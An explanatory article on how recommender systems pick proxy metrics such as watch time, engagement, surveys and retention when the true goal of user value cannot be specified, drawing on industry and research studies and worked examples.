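# Choosing proxy metrics for recommender systems when the true objective cannot be specified

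## What a recommender optimises, and the two places where a metric acts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as videos, social media posts, songs, products, news stories and job listings for each user of a service. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. It uses records of what the user did before, attributes of the user such as location, and features of the items.

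To rank items, the software needs a number by which to compare them. But what operators and users want from the feed, such as time well spent, satisfaction or a better informed public, has no ready-made number and cannot be observed directly. Operators therefore use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a goal they cannot measure directly or soon enough. Most metrics in the field are proxies because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) points out, a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value. The choice of proxy matters a good deal, since both software and teams of engineers may spend years optimising it.

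### How a feed comes together

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so the platform narrows them down in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses little computation to pick out items that might interest the user. Ranking scores every candidate, and re-ranking then adjusts the order, for example to break up a run of posts from one source.

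X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow its process in unusual detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the For You timeline through the 2025 version. When a user opens the timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found through models of the user's interests and interactions. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety, and a last step mixes in advertisements. The version X released in January 2026 has a new prediction model but, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), still adds up the weighted predictions to get one score per post.

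Facebook's short-video feed follows much the same plan. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes a lightweight model that cuts the pool to roughly 10 to 100 videos. Other models then predict how long the user will watch each video, whether they will watch to the end, and whether they will like it, skip it or hide it. Finally, the system ranks the videos by a score it computes for each.

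The ranking objective is the quantity that the algorithm computes for each user and item, and is designed to maximise when it orders the feed. Platforms commonly compute it with a value model, a formula that adds up predicted responses, each multiplied by a weight. In the simplest case, the objective is a single prediction, such as expected minutes of viewing.

### From star ratings to watch time

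Most of the responses these models predict are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues' 2022 survey defines engagement more carefully, as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By that definition, engagement is already a proxy.

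Early recommenders asked people for their opinion instead. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens invited readers of the discussion forum Usenet to rate posts with a single keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix did the same with stars. When it sent DVDs by post, a star rating was its main sign that a member had watched the film. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that few people would rate every post they read or every film they watched. Designers turned to things that users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from a reader's click history.

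Ratings could be uninformative even where they were plentiful. In 2009 YouTube published a chart titled *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, which showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. Viewers rated the videos they loved and didn't rate the rest. Netflix at one point had more than 10 billion star ratings, and over half its members had rated more than 50 titles, yet the company came to rely on viewing records. A Netflix executive told Variety that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Quartz reported that some subscribers took the stars for a measure of quality and rated the titles they aspired to watch above the ones they actually watched. In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down.

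Netflix concluded that viewing behaviour was a better guide than star ratings. But the ratings may have reflected what members valued when they thought about it, while the viewing records reflected what they chose when tired. The viewing data alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

Behavioural signals also encouraged clickbait. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note in *What are you optimizing for?* that a system that shows people whatever they are most likely to click rewards a catchy title over a good article. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the feed, and YouTube switched from counting views to counting minutes watched.

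### How a team judges a change

People decide what goes into the software, and on large platforms they decide mostly by experiment. An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to either a changed product or the existing one. Because the assignment is random, a public holiday or a football final affects both groups alike. The difference between the groups' average values of a metric then estimates the change's effect on that metric, called the treatment effect.

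Treatment effects tend to be small. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment at Netflix in which about two months of improvements to the algorithm raised the number of days on which members played something by 0.21%. But Moehring and colleagues estimate that some platforms run thousands or even tens of thousands of tests a year, many lasting days or weeks, and that these lead to dozens or hundreds of changes to the recommendation algorithms each year. A metric that slightly influences each decision to adopt a change can therefore alter the product substantially over time.

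At the end of a test, a team reads off a platform-level metric, which is one number for the whole service or for a test group, such as average daily viewing or the share of users who report that they are satisfied. A single test yields many of these metrics, and they can disagree. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a test of a new watch-time model in which videos per session rose by 9.26%, from 28.52 to 31.16, while total viewing time fell by 0.03% and likes rose by 0.10%. Whether that result counts as a success depends on which metric the team chose as its goal.

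Labelling a proxy with the name of the goal can hide the fact that a proxy was chosen. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), an industrial paper on short video, lists watch time and time in the app among its "user satisfaction metrics", although neither involves asking users whether they are satisfied.

### A goal for managers or an objective for the algorithm

An organisation and a program can both use the same metric. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) proposes that companies choose a measure of well-being and use it as a "managerial performance measure and/or an algorithmic objective". He treats both uses as optimisation.

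When a metric serves as a management goal, the company uses it to choose which product changes to launch. Many technology firms give each team an objective with a few numerical targets, and pay may depend on meeting them. The team proposes changes, tests them and keeps the ones that improve its number. It can change anything it controls, including the screen layout, the default settings, the notifications and the ranking formula itself. Stray gives the example of a social media team that is responsible for its users' well-being and so decides to replace personalised ranking with chronological order. An algorithm that scores posts could not make this decision, because it cannot choose whether posts are scored.

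When the metric is an objective inside the algorithm, it is part of the calculation that orders each feed. It affects every request within a fraction of a second, differently for each user, and no manager reviews the result. But its reach is narrower, because it can only rank some candidates above others.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues divide the ground a little more finely. Suppose that designers have a classifier for clickbait, that is, a model that has learned from human-labelled examples to recognise it. They can bring the classifier to bear at three points:

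- **Training.** They add the amount of clickbait as a further objective while the recommendation model is learning.
- **Launch.** They track the share of clickbait across the service as a headline number and prefer to launch changes that reduce it.
- **Serving.** They remove the items that the classifier flags, or move them down, as the system puts a feed together.

Managers use the metric to decide what to launch, and the algorithm uses it in training and serving. The three uses can occur together, and a team that watches a metric at launch will often improve it by changing training or serving.

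Instagram Feed uses metrics at both levels. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that scores a few hundred candidates per request by a weighted sum of predictions. Engineers tune the weights against a few north-star metrics, the slow outcomes that a company treats as its main goals, and test every new term in a live randomised experiment. One term applies to recommended posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. It raises a post's score when the viewer's predicted chance of tapping "See more", which requests similar posts, is above the average for the other such candidates in that request. In testing, the term raised Instagram's measure of interest in these posts by 0.63% and cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%. People at Instagram weighed these two platform-level metrics against each other and launched the term. The ranker now applies it to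 each post without using either metric.

Outsiders see much less of the management level. European law requires large platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, but Moehring and colleagues found in 2025 that the disclosures listed signals and predictions and none of the metrics companies used to judge the recommender or the team behind it.

### One video service, two numbers

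For example, a hypothetical video service asks a random sample of users each month whether they are satisfied with the service, and its product team is accountable for the share who say yes. Its ranker has a simpler task. It predicts how many minutes each user would watch of each candidate video, and puts the video with the highest prediction first.

One evening a user opens the app, and the two leading candidates are a lesson on repairing a bicycle and a compilation of celebrity quarrels. The app predicts that the user will watch the lesson for four minutes and the compilation for eleven, so it ranks the compilation first. The user watches it for eleven minutes, as predicted. Much the same happens most evenings, and in the survey at the end of the month, the user thinks of the hours spent watching quarrels and ticks "not satisfied".

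Now the team runs two A/B tests against the existing product, each for a month so that the survey can register the result. One group gets a more accurate model of watch time. Another gets the old model, but with autoplay off by default, so that the next video no longer starts by itself. The figures are as invented as the service:

| Group | Minutes watched per user per day | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
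| Existing product | 40.0 | 62.0% |
| More accurate watch-time model | 40.8 | 61.0% |
| Autoplay off by default | 39.0 | 63.1% |

With 50,000 survey answers in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points, so the team can take both changes in satisfaction seriously. The new model does better on the ranker's objective, because it finds videos that people watch for longer, but the team rejects it and launches the autoplay change. The ranker could not have made that change, because it only orders videos and does not control whether the next one starts automatically. After the launch, the ranker still puts the quarrels above the bicycle lesson, because the team used its goal to change the rest of the product and left the ranker's objective as it was.

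The two numbers can rise together. A fix for videos that keep stalling would probably raise both. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a week-long test on a real short-video platform in which watch time and questionnaire satisfaction both rose. But the engineers had trained that model on questionnaire answers, so satisfaction was already part of what the system was optimising. The invented service has no such input. Its team also can't simply make the monthly share the ranker's new objective, because the ranker needs a number for each video, and each user gives one answer for a month in which they may have watched several hundred videos.

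## Why the true objective cannot be written down

Keeping users entertained is a clear enough goal for a social media company but, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, it doesn't determine which post to show to which user at a given moment. Four obstacles prevent a company from turning such a goal into a formula. Nobody can observe how much an item is worth to a user, people often choose things they would rather not choose, many outcomes arrive long after the ranking, and the people a feed affects want different things from it. Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place. For example, a company that could measure satisfaction perfectly would still have to decide whose satisfaction counts.

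### Nobody can observe value

Social scientists use the word construct for something they want to measure but cannot observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied social scientists' measurement methods to computer systems. To measure a construct, researchers choose things they can observe, such as income and education, and state how they assume these relate to it. Averaging many payslips gives a better figure for income but doesn't make income a better measure of socioeconomic status. In the same way, a platform with a billion viewing records knows watch time very precisely but may still know little about value.

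Jacobs and Wallach propose two kinds of test. Reliability asks whether similar inputs give similar results. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a computed measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, which says more about the measure than about the teaching. Construct validity asks whether the measure captures what it is supposed to capture. It is a matter of degree, and has seven aspects, which a team could apply to watch time like this:

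| Aspect of validity | General question | Applied to watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do videos that people love score above ones they leave running? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Does a two-minute answer that saved the user an hour get credit for it? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Do people rate the videos they watch for longer more highly? |
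| Discriminant | Does it pick up other constructs by accident? | Do minutes rise merely because the videos are longer? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | Do people who watch more keep their subscriptions? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Do minutes fall when videos stall, as value presumably does? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do creators start to pad their videos? |

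A model can predict its proxy well and still fail these tests. Some American health systems used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, with future costs as the measure of need. But patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness, so even accurate cost predictions would understate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach recount, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, a lower share than one would expect given large racial disparities in health.

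Value is also hard to observe because it depends on what the user would otherwise have done. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines the benefit of a recommendation as the gain over the user's next-best alternative. Its example is someone who crosses town through traffic to a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. A recommender can record the trip to the restaurant, but it can't observe how much the user would have enjoyed the café.

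### People choose what they would rather not

Suppose a party guest empties a bowl of crisps while hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models a platform in the host's position. The platform's only goal in the model is to make its users better off, so advertising revenue cannot explain its mistakes.

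Each user has an impulsive self and a deliberative self, and the model treats the wishes of the deliberative self as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberative self, for as long as it wants more.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that it still wants more.
- *W* is what the user gives up per item by not doing something else.
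- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The authors call this moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. The deliberative self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it is ready to leave, but it can't do so until the impulsive self loses interest, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of those costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

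Items consumed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberative self doesn't open the app at all. With illustrative values of *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the user wants five items, and greater moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items consumed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
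| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Consumption peaks at 15 items, when *p* is 10/11 and the net value is zero. If a platform gradually raised *p*, its sessions would grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Suppose the platform instead makes its content more rewarding, so that the user wants six items rather than five. The session lasts six items, as it does when *p* is 0.5, but the net value is 12 instead of 9. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

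Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for the user for only two reasons. The engagement-maximising content may be more moreish, meaning that it makes the user want to keep consuming more. Or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

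They also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above *α*, and that the average value of each piece of content lies within *β* of *v*₀. If the platform maximises engagement, the user then loses at most 2*βT* + *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*), where *T* is the length of a session with the content that is best for the user. This loss approaches zero as *α* and *β* do.

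Moreishness does not always make the user worse off, because absorbing content may also be better. If *v* in the example rises from 3 by the same amount as *p* rises from 0, the net value climbs to about 11.5 at a *p* of roughly 0.55, then falls.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that the items in a session all come from the same mix. It proves that more consumption can mean less value. How often that happens on a real service depends on the content and can't be determined from the model.

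### Outcomes arrive late

A ranker must score a video in a fraction of a second, but the user may not know for weeks whether it was worth watching. Stray and colleagues' 2022 survey notes that values work on different time scales. Entertainment satisfies a need now, while informative content may become useful later, and benefits to society often take longer still. The delay is also a commercial problem, because a subscription service depends on retention, which is whether users come back over a stated period. Stray and colleagues judge that current recommenders have difficulty with outcomes of this kind.

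Delay also makes it hard to assign credit. A subscriber may cancel because of any of hundreds of recommendations, or because of the price.

### The people affected disagree

A recommender affects its users, the people who make the content, the company that runs it and people who never use it. In 2021 Stray and colleagues gave the example of driving directions that shorten drivers' journeys by sending them through a quiet neighbourhood, which makes life worse for its residents. Users also care about what other users see, which is why they flag posts as false.

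Sometimes the conflict concerns a single user. The 2022 survey asks whether it is acceptable, or even obligatory, for a platform to withhold dieting videos a user has asked for if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research indicates that the videos harm such people. An accurate measure of the user's preference would not answer this question, because the dispute is about whether that preference should determine what the platform shows.

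Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when people hold several conflicting ideas of what it means. They argue that debates over rival formulas for fairness are often debates about values. Stating these debates mathematically makes them harder to follow for the people with the most at stake. An objective such as "a better informed public" can be contested in the same way, since one editor may take it to mean a public that knows more facts and another a public that hears from more sides.

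A group can sometimes settle such a conflict through a procedure. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. Deliveries were then allocated by a vote in which each model ranked the options and each option earned points according to its rank. The researchers reported that food was distributed better, and participants thought the new system was fairer. The resulting objective was usable, but it was a compromise among the people who took part. Such a process would be harder to arrange on a platform with a billion users. Values also compete within one person, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users weigh them.

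### Defining the goal as what users do

A designer could try to avoid these difficulties by defining what users want, most simply as whatever they choose. Economists call this revealed preference, and engagement-based rankers in effect use this definition.

Revealed preferences fail as a definition of the true objective because people act for many reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects that these preferences mix a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and offer no way to separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others.

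*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters in practice. The study recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. It used a language model to label the basic values, such as tradition or caring, expressed in each person's feed, and compared them with the values the person claimed to hold. Posts from the accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the algorithm amplified when it chose among those posts tended to run against their stated values, with an average correlation of −0.150.

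Replies may be part of the reason. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply because they disagree. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a ranker of this kind can show people more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and they had only 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm remained misaligned for Democrats, at −0.199, but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

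### Defining it as what users say now

The next candidate is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Some research systems already build feeds entirely from these answers, and *Compass* (2026) describes how language models now let users state their preferences in ordinary sentences.

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of preference comes from Twitter, before it became X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from the person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, answered questions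 about emotions and politics for each one, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,730 usable responses.

Overall, people liked the tweets from Twitter's ranking very slightly better than the newest ones. On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", their answers averaged 0.526 for the ranked tweets and 0.507 for the newest, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than the newest-first order by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. Engineers who judged the ranking by time spent would have concluded that users clearly preferred it.

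Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had judged, they took the ten with the best answers. The table shows how both rankings differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking | Stated-preference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 |
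| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 |

The feed that people said they wanted was happier and much less angry and partisan than the one Twitter gave them, but it was also more one-sided. Nearly all the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. The two rankings did not differ significantly in how they changed readers' feelings about either side. Many tweets tied on a three-point scale, and the researchers could avoid much of the one-sidedness by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This reduced hostility sharply without any extra exposure to the reader's own side.

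The simulation was exploratory, unlike the main comparison, which was preregistered. It used only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit captured a single moment, so it did not measure how a ranking changes what people write and whom they follow over time.

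Using stated preference to define the goal has a problem, though, that a larger study would not fix. The study asked people whether they wanted to see such tweets, and people can sincerely want to see attacks on their opponents. Their answers don't reflect the interests of those opponents or of anyone else the feed affects.

### Defining it as what users endorse on reflection

A third definition is what people would approve of after thinking about it with good information. Stray and colleagues favour judgements of this kind over immediate ones, and note that many people watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. They suggest showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to reflect and then asking how well it matched their goals.

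This definition comes closest to what most people mean by value, and it accounts for the crisps example. But someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. Economists have proposed setting aside choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or correcting preferences for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on an outside judgement about which conditions disqualify a choice or how much information is enough. A user who reflects on a late night of videos may regret it after reading about sleep, but might defend it after talking with the friends who watched along. The definition gives no rule for choosing between these two verdicts.

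It also has the same problems described earlier. The judgement arrives a month late and covers hundreds of items at once. Two people can reflect carefully and still disagree about what the feed should do.

### The case for behaviour

Behaviour is still useful evidence. Economists have traditionally trusted it more than survey answers, because what people say may not predict what they do, and because respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Saying "yes" to a documentary takes a second, but watching it takes an hour that the viewer could have spent on something else, so a viewer can't easily fake an interest in documentaries by watching them. Behaviour is also easy to collect. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observing users does, and some users never answer them.

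The answers can be biased, as Netflix found with its aspirational star ratings. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Errors like these do not average out in a larger sample, and they can distort comparisons between groups.

Suppose a subscription service ranks videos by what customers say in surveys they prefer, and more customers leave. Its managers could conclude that the customers had never really wanted the service, or that they had misreported what they enjoyed. The survey answers can't show which explanation is right. Cancelling is also probably a more deliberate choice than letting the next video play.

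Some behaviour is therefore better evidence of what users value than other behaviour. In the data from X, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked or reposted reflected their stated values much better than their replies did. In the crisps model, a change that lengthens visits suggests better content if it also brings in more users, and moreish content if it drives other users away.

According to Milli and colleagues, most people who want to give stated preferences more weight also want to keep using engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest one way to combine the two by using a small number of survey answers to find out where behaviour is a reliable guide. A platform could ask people how worthwhile a session was and compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish,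 and the platform should stop treating every extra minute as a gain.

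## Judging the whole platform by aggregate satisfaction and retention

A satisfaction survey, such as the monthly one at the invented video service, requires no predictions about individual videos. The answers cover everything the user encountered, including adverts, notifications and loading times. But most changes to a ranking affect satisfaction so little that a company may need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect them.

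### Running a satisfaction survey

Google, for example, began developing its Happiness Tracking Surveys in 2006 and came to use them in dozens of products (Müller and Sedley, 2014, *HaTS*).

Feedback forms that are open to everyone attract people who have just run into a problem, so Google chooses whom to ask at random. It divides a product's users into random groups, one for each week of the year. It samples people rather than page views, because sampling page views would make heavy users much more likely to be chosen. Anyone who has seen an invitation doesn't get another for 12 weeks, so Google can invite at most about 8% of users in any week.

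Rest periods between surveys can bias a sample. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes this risk at LinkedIn, which waits 90 days before sending a member the same email survey again. If LinkedIn drew a random sample of eligible members every day, it would pick heavy users early and then have to exclude them, so later samples would contain too many occasional users. Instead, it randomly assigns members to a large number of buckets and surveys one bucket a day, so each bucket's rest period is over before its next turn.

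Google shows the invitation while people are using the product, so that they don't have to rely on memory. LinkedIn compared members who were due to see surveys in its app with members who were not, and found that these interruptions reduced its business metrics for a short time. The effect later disappeared when the rest periods between surveys were long enough.

Google's main satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied or dissatisfied are you with [product]?" It includes both "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" to avoid suggesting an answer, and it comes before any question about particular features because earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. The scale has seven points, each labeled in words, from "Extremely dissatisfied" to "Extremely satisfied". Google has since added smiley faces to get more people to respond, and *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley* describes research into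 how users interpret them.

There are several ways to turn the answers into one number. A team can score them from 1 to 7 and take the mean, which gives every step equal weight. Or it can report the share of people who chose one of the three "satisfied" answers, which doesn't change when someone goes from slightly to extremely satisfied. LinkedIn uses the net promoter score, for which people rate how likely they are to recommend the product from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it rises when someone moves from 8 to 9 but not when someone moves from 0 to 6.

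### Correcting for people who do not answer

In LinkedIn's study of its mobile apps, about 0.6% of members responded to the survey. If a fraction *r* of people respond, with an average score of *μ*ᵣ, and the rest would have averaged *μ*ₙ, the survey overstates the true average by (1 − *r*)(*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₙ). When *r* is 0.006, this error is almost the entire difference between the two groups' averages, and inviting more people doesn't reduce it.

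The usual remedy is weighting. In the United States, 0.96% of LinkedIn members who were actively looking for a job responded, against 0.16% of the others, and the job seekers' net promoter score was 22.1 points higher. If 20% of members were job seekers, they would supply 60% of the answers and raise the overall score by about 8.8 points. An analyst can correct this by calculating a score for each group and weighting the two scores 20 to 80.

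LinkedIn weighted its survey answers by job seeking and level of activity, which lowered the American score by 6.5 points. A more elaborate regression method lowered it by 6.4. The two methods relied on nearly the same facts about members, so their agreement is weak evidence that either removed the bias. Neither can correct for a difference between job seekers who respond and those who don't, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remains. *USM* (2024) describes a newer approach that trains a model to predict each user's chance of submitting a survey and uses the predictions to adjust the results of A/B tests.

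Müller and Sedley argue that survey non-response matters less when a team compares two versions of a product, because the bias is the same in both groups. That is reasonable for a small ranking change, but Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesign are more likely to respond in the new version than in the old one. A team should therefore check whether the two groups respond at the same rate before trusting the comparison.

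### How many answers a test needs

Suppose that a share *p* of users are satisfied and that each group in an A/B test supplies *n* answers. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary, with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By convention, a team treats a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance would produce in only 5% of tests. But if the true effect were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the effect *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the number of answers needed in each group:

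*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

If 70% of users are satisfied and the team wants to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 0.21/0.002², or about 823,000. The table also shows how many views each group would need if the service got one answer per 10,000 views:

| Change to detect (percentage points) | Answers per group | Views per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8,200 | 82 million |
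| 1.0 | 33,000 | 329 million |
| 0.5 | 132,000 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 823,000 | 8.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 3.3 million | 33 billion |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many survey answers. Google often aims for 400 or 1,000 answers per period, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points. Those samples are large enough to show that a redesign has gone badly, but far too small for an ordinary ranking test.

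Even large changes usually have small effects on aggregate measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles evidence from specialists at seven platforms and from leaked documents. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018 to favour interactions between people, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Other measures, such as satisfaction with the news feed, changed very little or not significantly, despite large samples. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

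Small services have more trouble getting enough survey responses. POPROX, an academic platform that has emailed personalised news to subscribers since January 2025, particularly needs surveys because many subscribers read the headlines without clicking. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that the platform sends a short survey each week, rotates the topics over five weeks and measures each topic with a single question. Even so, very few subscribers respond.

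### Retention and daily use

Measuring retention doesn't require asking users anything, because the service already records who comes back. A related metric, daily active users, is the number of people who use the service on a given day. Schultzberg (2026) writes in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that long-term retention is often the ultimate business goal at Spotify.

Retention is measured for every user, so it is much more precise than a survey. With ten million users in each group and a retention rate of 70%, a test can detect a change as small as about 0.06 percentage points. If 0.6% of those users answered a satisfaction survey, the test would have 60,000 answers per group and could detect a change as small as about 0.74 percentage points.

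But retention is a weaker measure of how much people value the service. In the crisps model, retention would not fall until moreishness had used up all the net value of a visit. On a real service, people may also return out of habit or because their friends are there.

Retention also responds slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, a ranking change on social media takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, about 15% of it is visible after a week and 28% after two. Yet most experiments last two weeks or less, according to an earlier survey of 13 organisations that the paper cites. A subscription service that renews monthly has a similar problem, because many subscribers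 will not reach a renewal decision during the test.

Short tests also over-represent heavy users and miss people who don't open the app during the test, including some the company may most want to win back. Few teams can wait months for each result, so most use faster metrics to predict the long-term effect.

### Measures of well-being

People can be satisfied with an app that does them little good, so some researchers propose asking users about their lives instead. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* advises companies to use established questions rather than invent their own. The most common is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The answers depend little on passing moods, and the question works similarly across countries.

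A single question gives only a rough picture of well-being. In 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics began asking people to rate four things from 0 to 10: how satisfied they were with life, how worthwhile the things they did were, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. The National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) reproduces the wording. IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard, catalogues indicators from many such sources for teams that build AI systems. Stray and colleagues drew on it for their 2022 list of values relevant to recommenders. A team using the catalogue must still decide which indicators matter for its product.

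Life satisfaction also depends on health, work and family, so changing a feed is unlikely to move it much. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some with its new ranking and some who had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small.

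Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) also detected no change in well-being in a more recent experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people, for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties and increased reports of negative experiences on the platforms. Keeping people in such a study is hard. The first survey drew 16,823 responses and the last only 3,739, although the researchers found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

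These results suggest that a well-being survey is a poor test of whether to launch a particular change. They do not show that social media has no effect on well-being, because an experiment that changes some users' feeds leaves their friends' feeds as they were and gives creators little reason to post anything different.

### Combining metrics in a launch decision

Because each metric misses something, companies use several at once. A success metric is one that a change should improve, while a guardrail metric is one that it must not worsen by more than a set margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out Spotify's rule, which recommends a launch only if all of these conditions hold:

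- At least one success metric has improved significantly.
- The data rule out a loss beyond the margin on every guardrail metric.
- No success or guardrail metric has significantly worsened, nor has any other metric on a watch list, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- The experiment passes checks on its own quality, such as whether the groups are the expected size.

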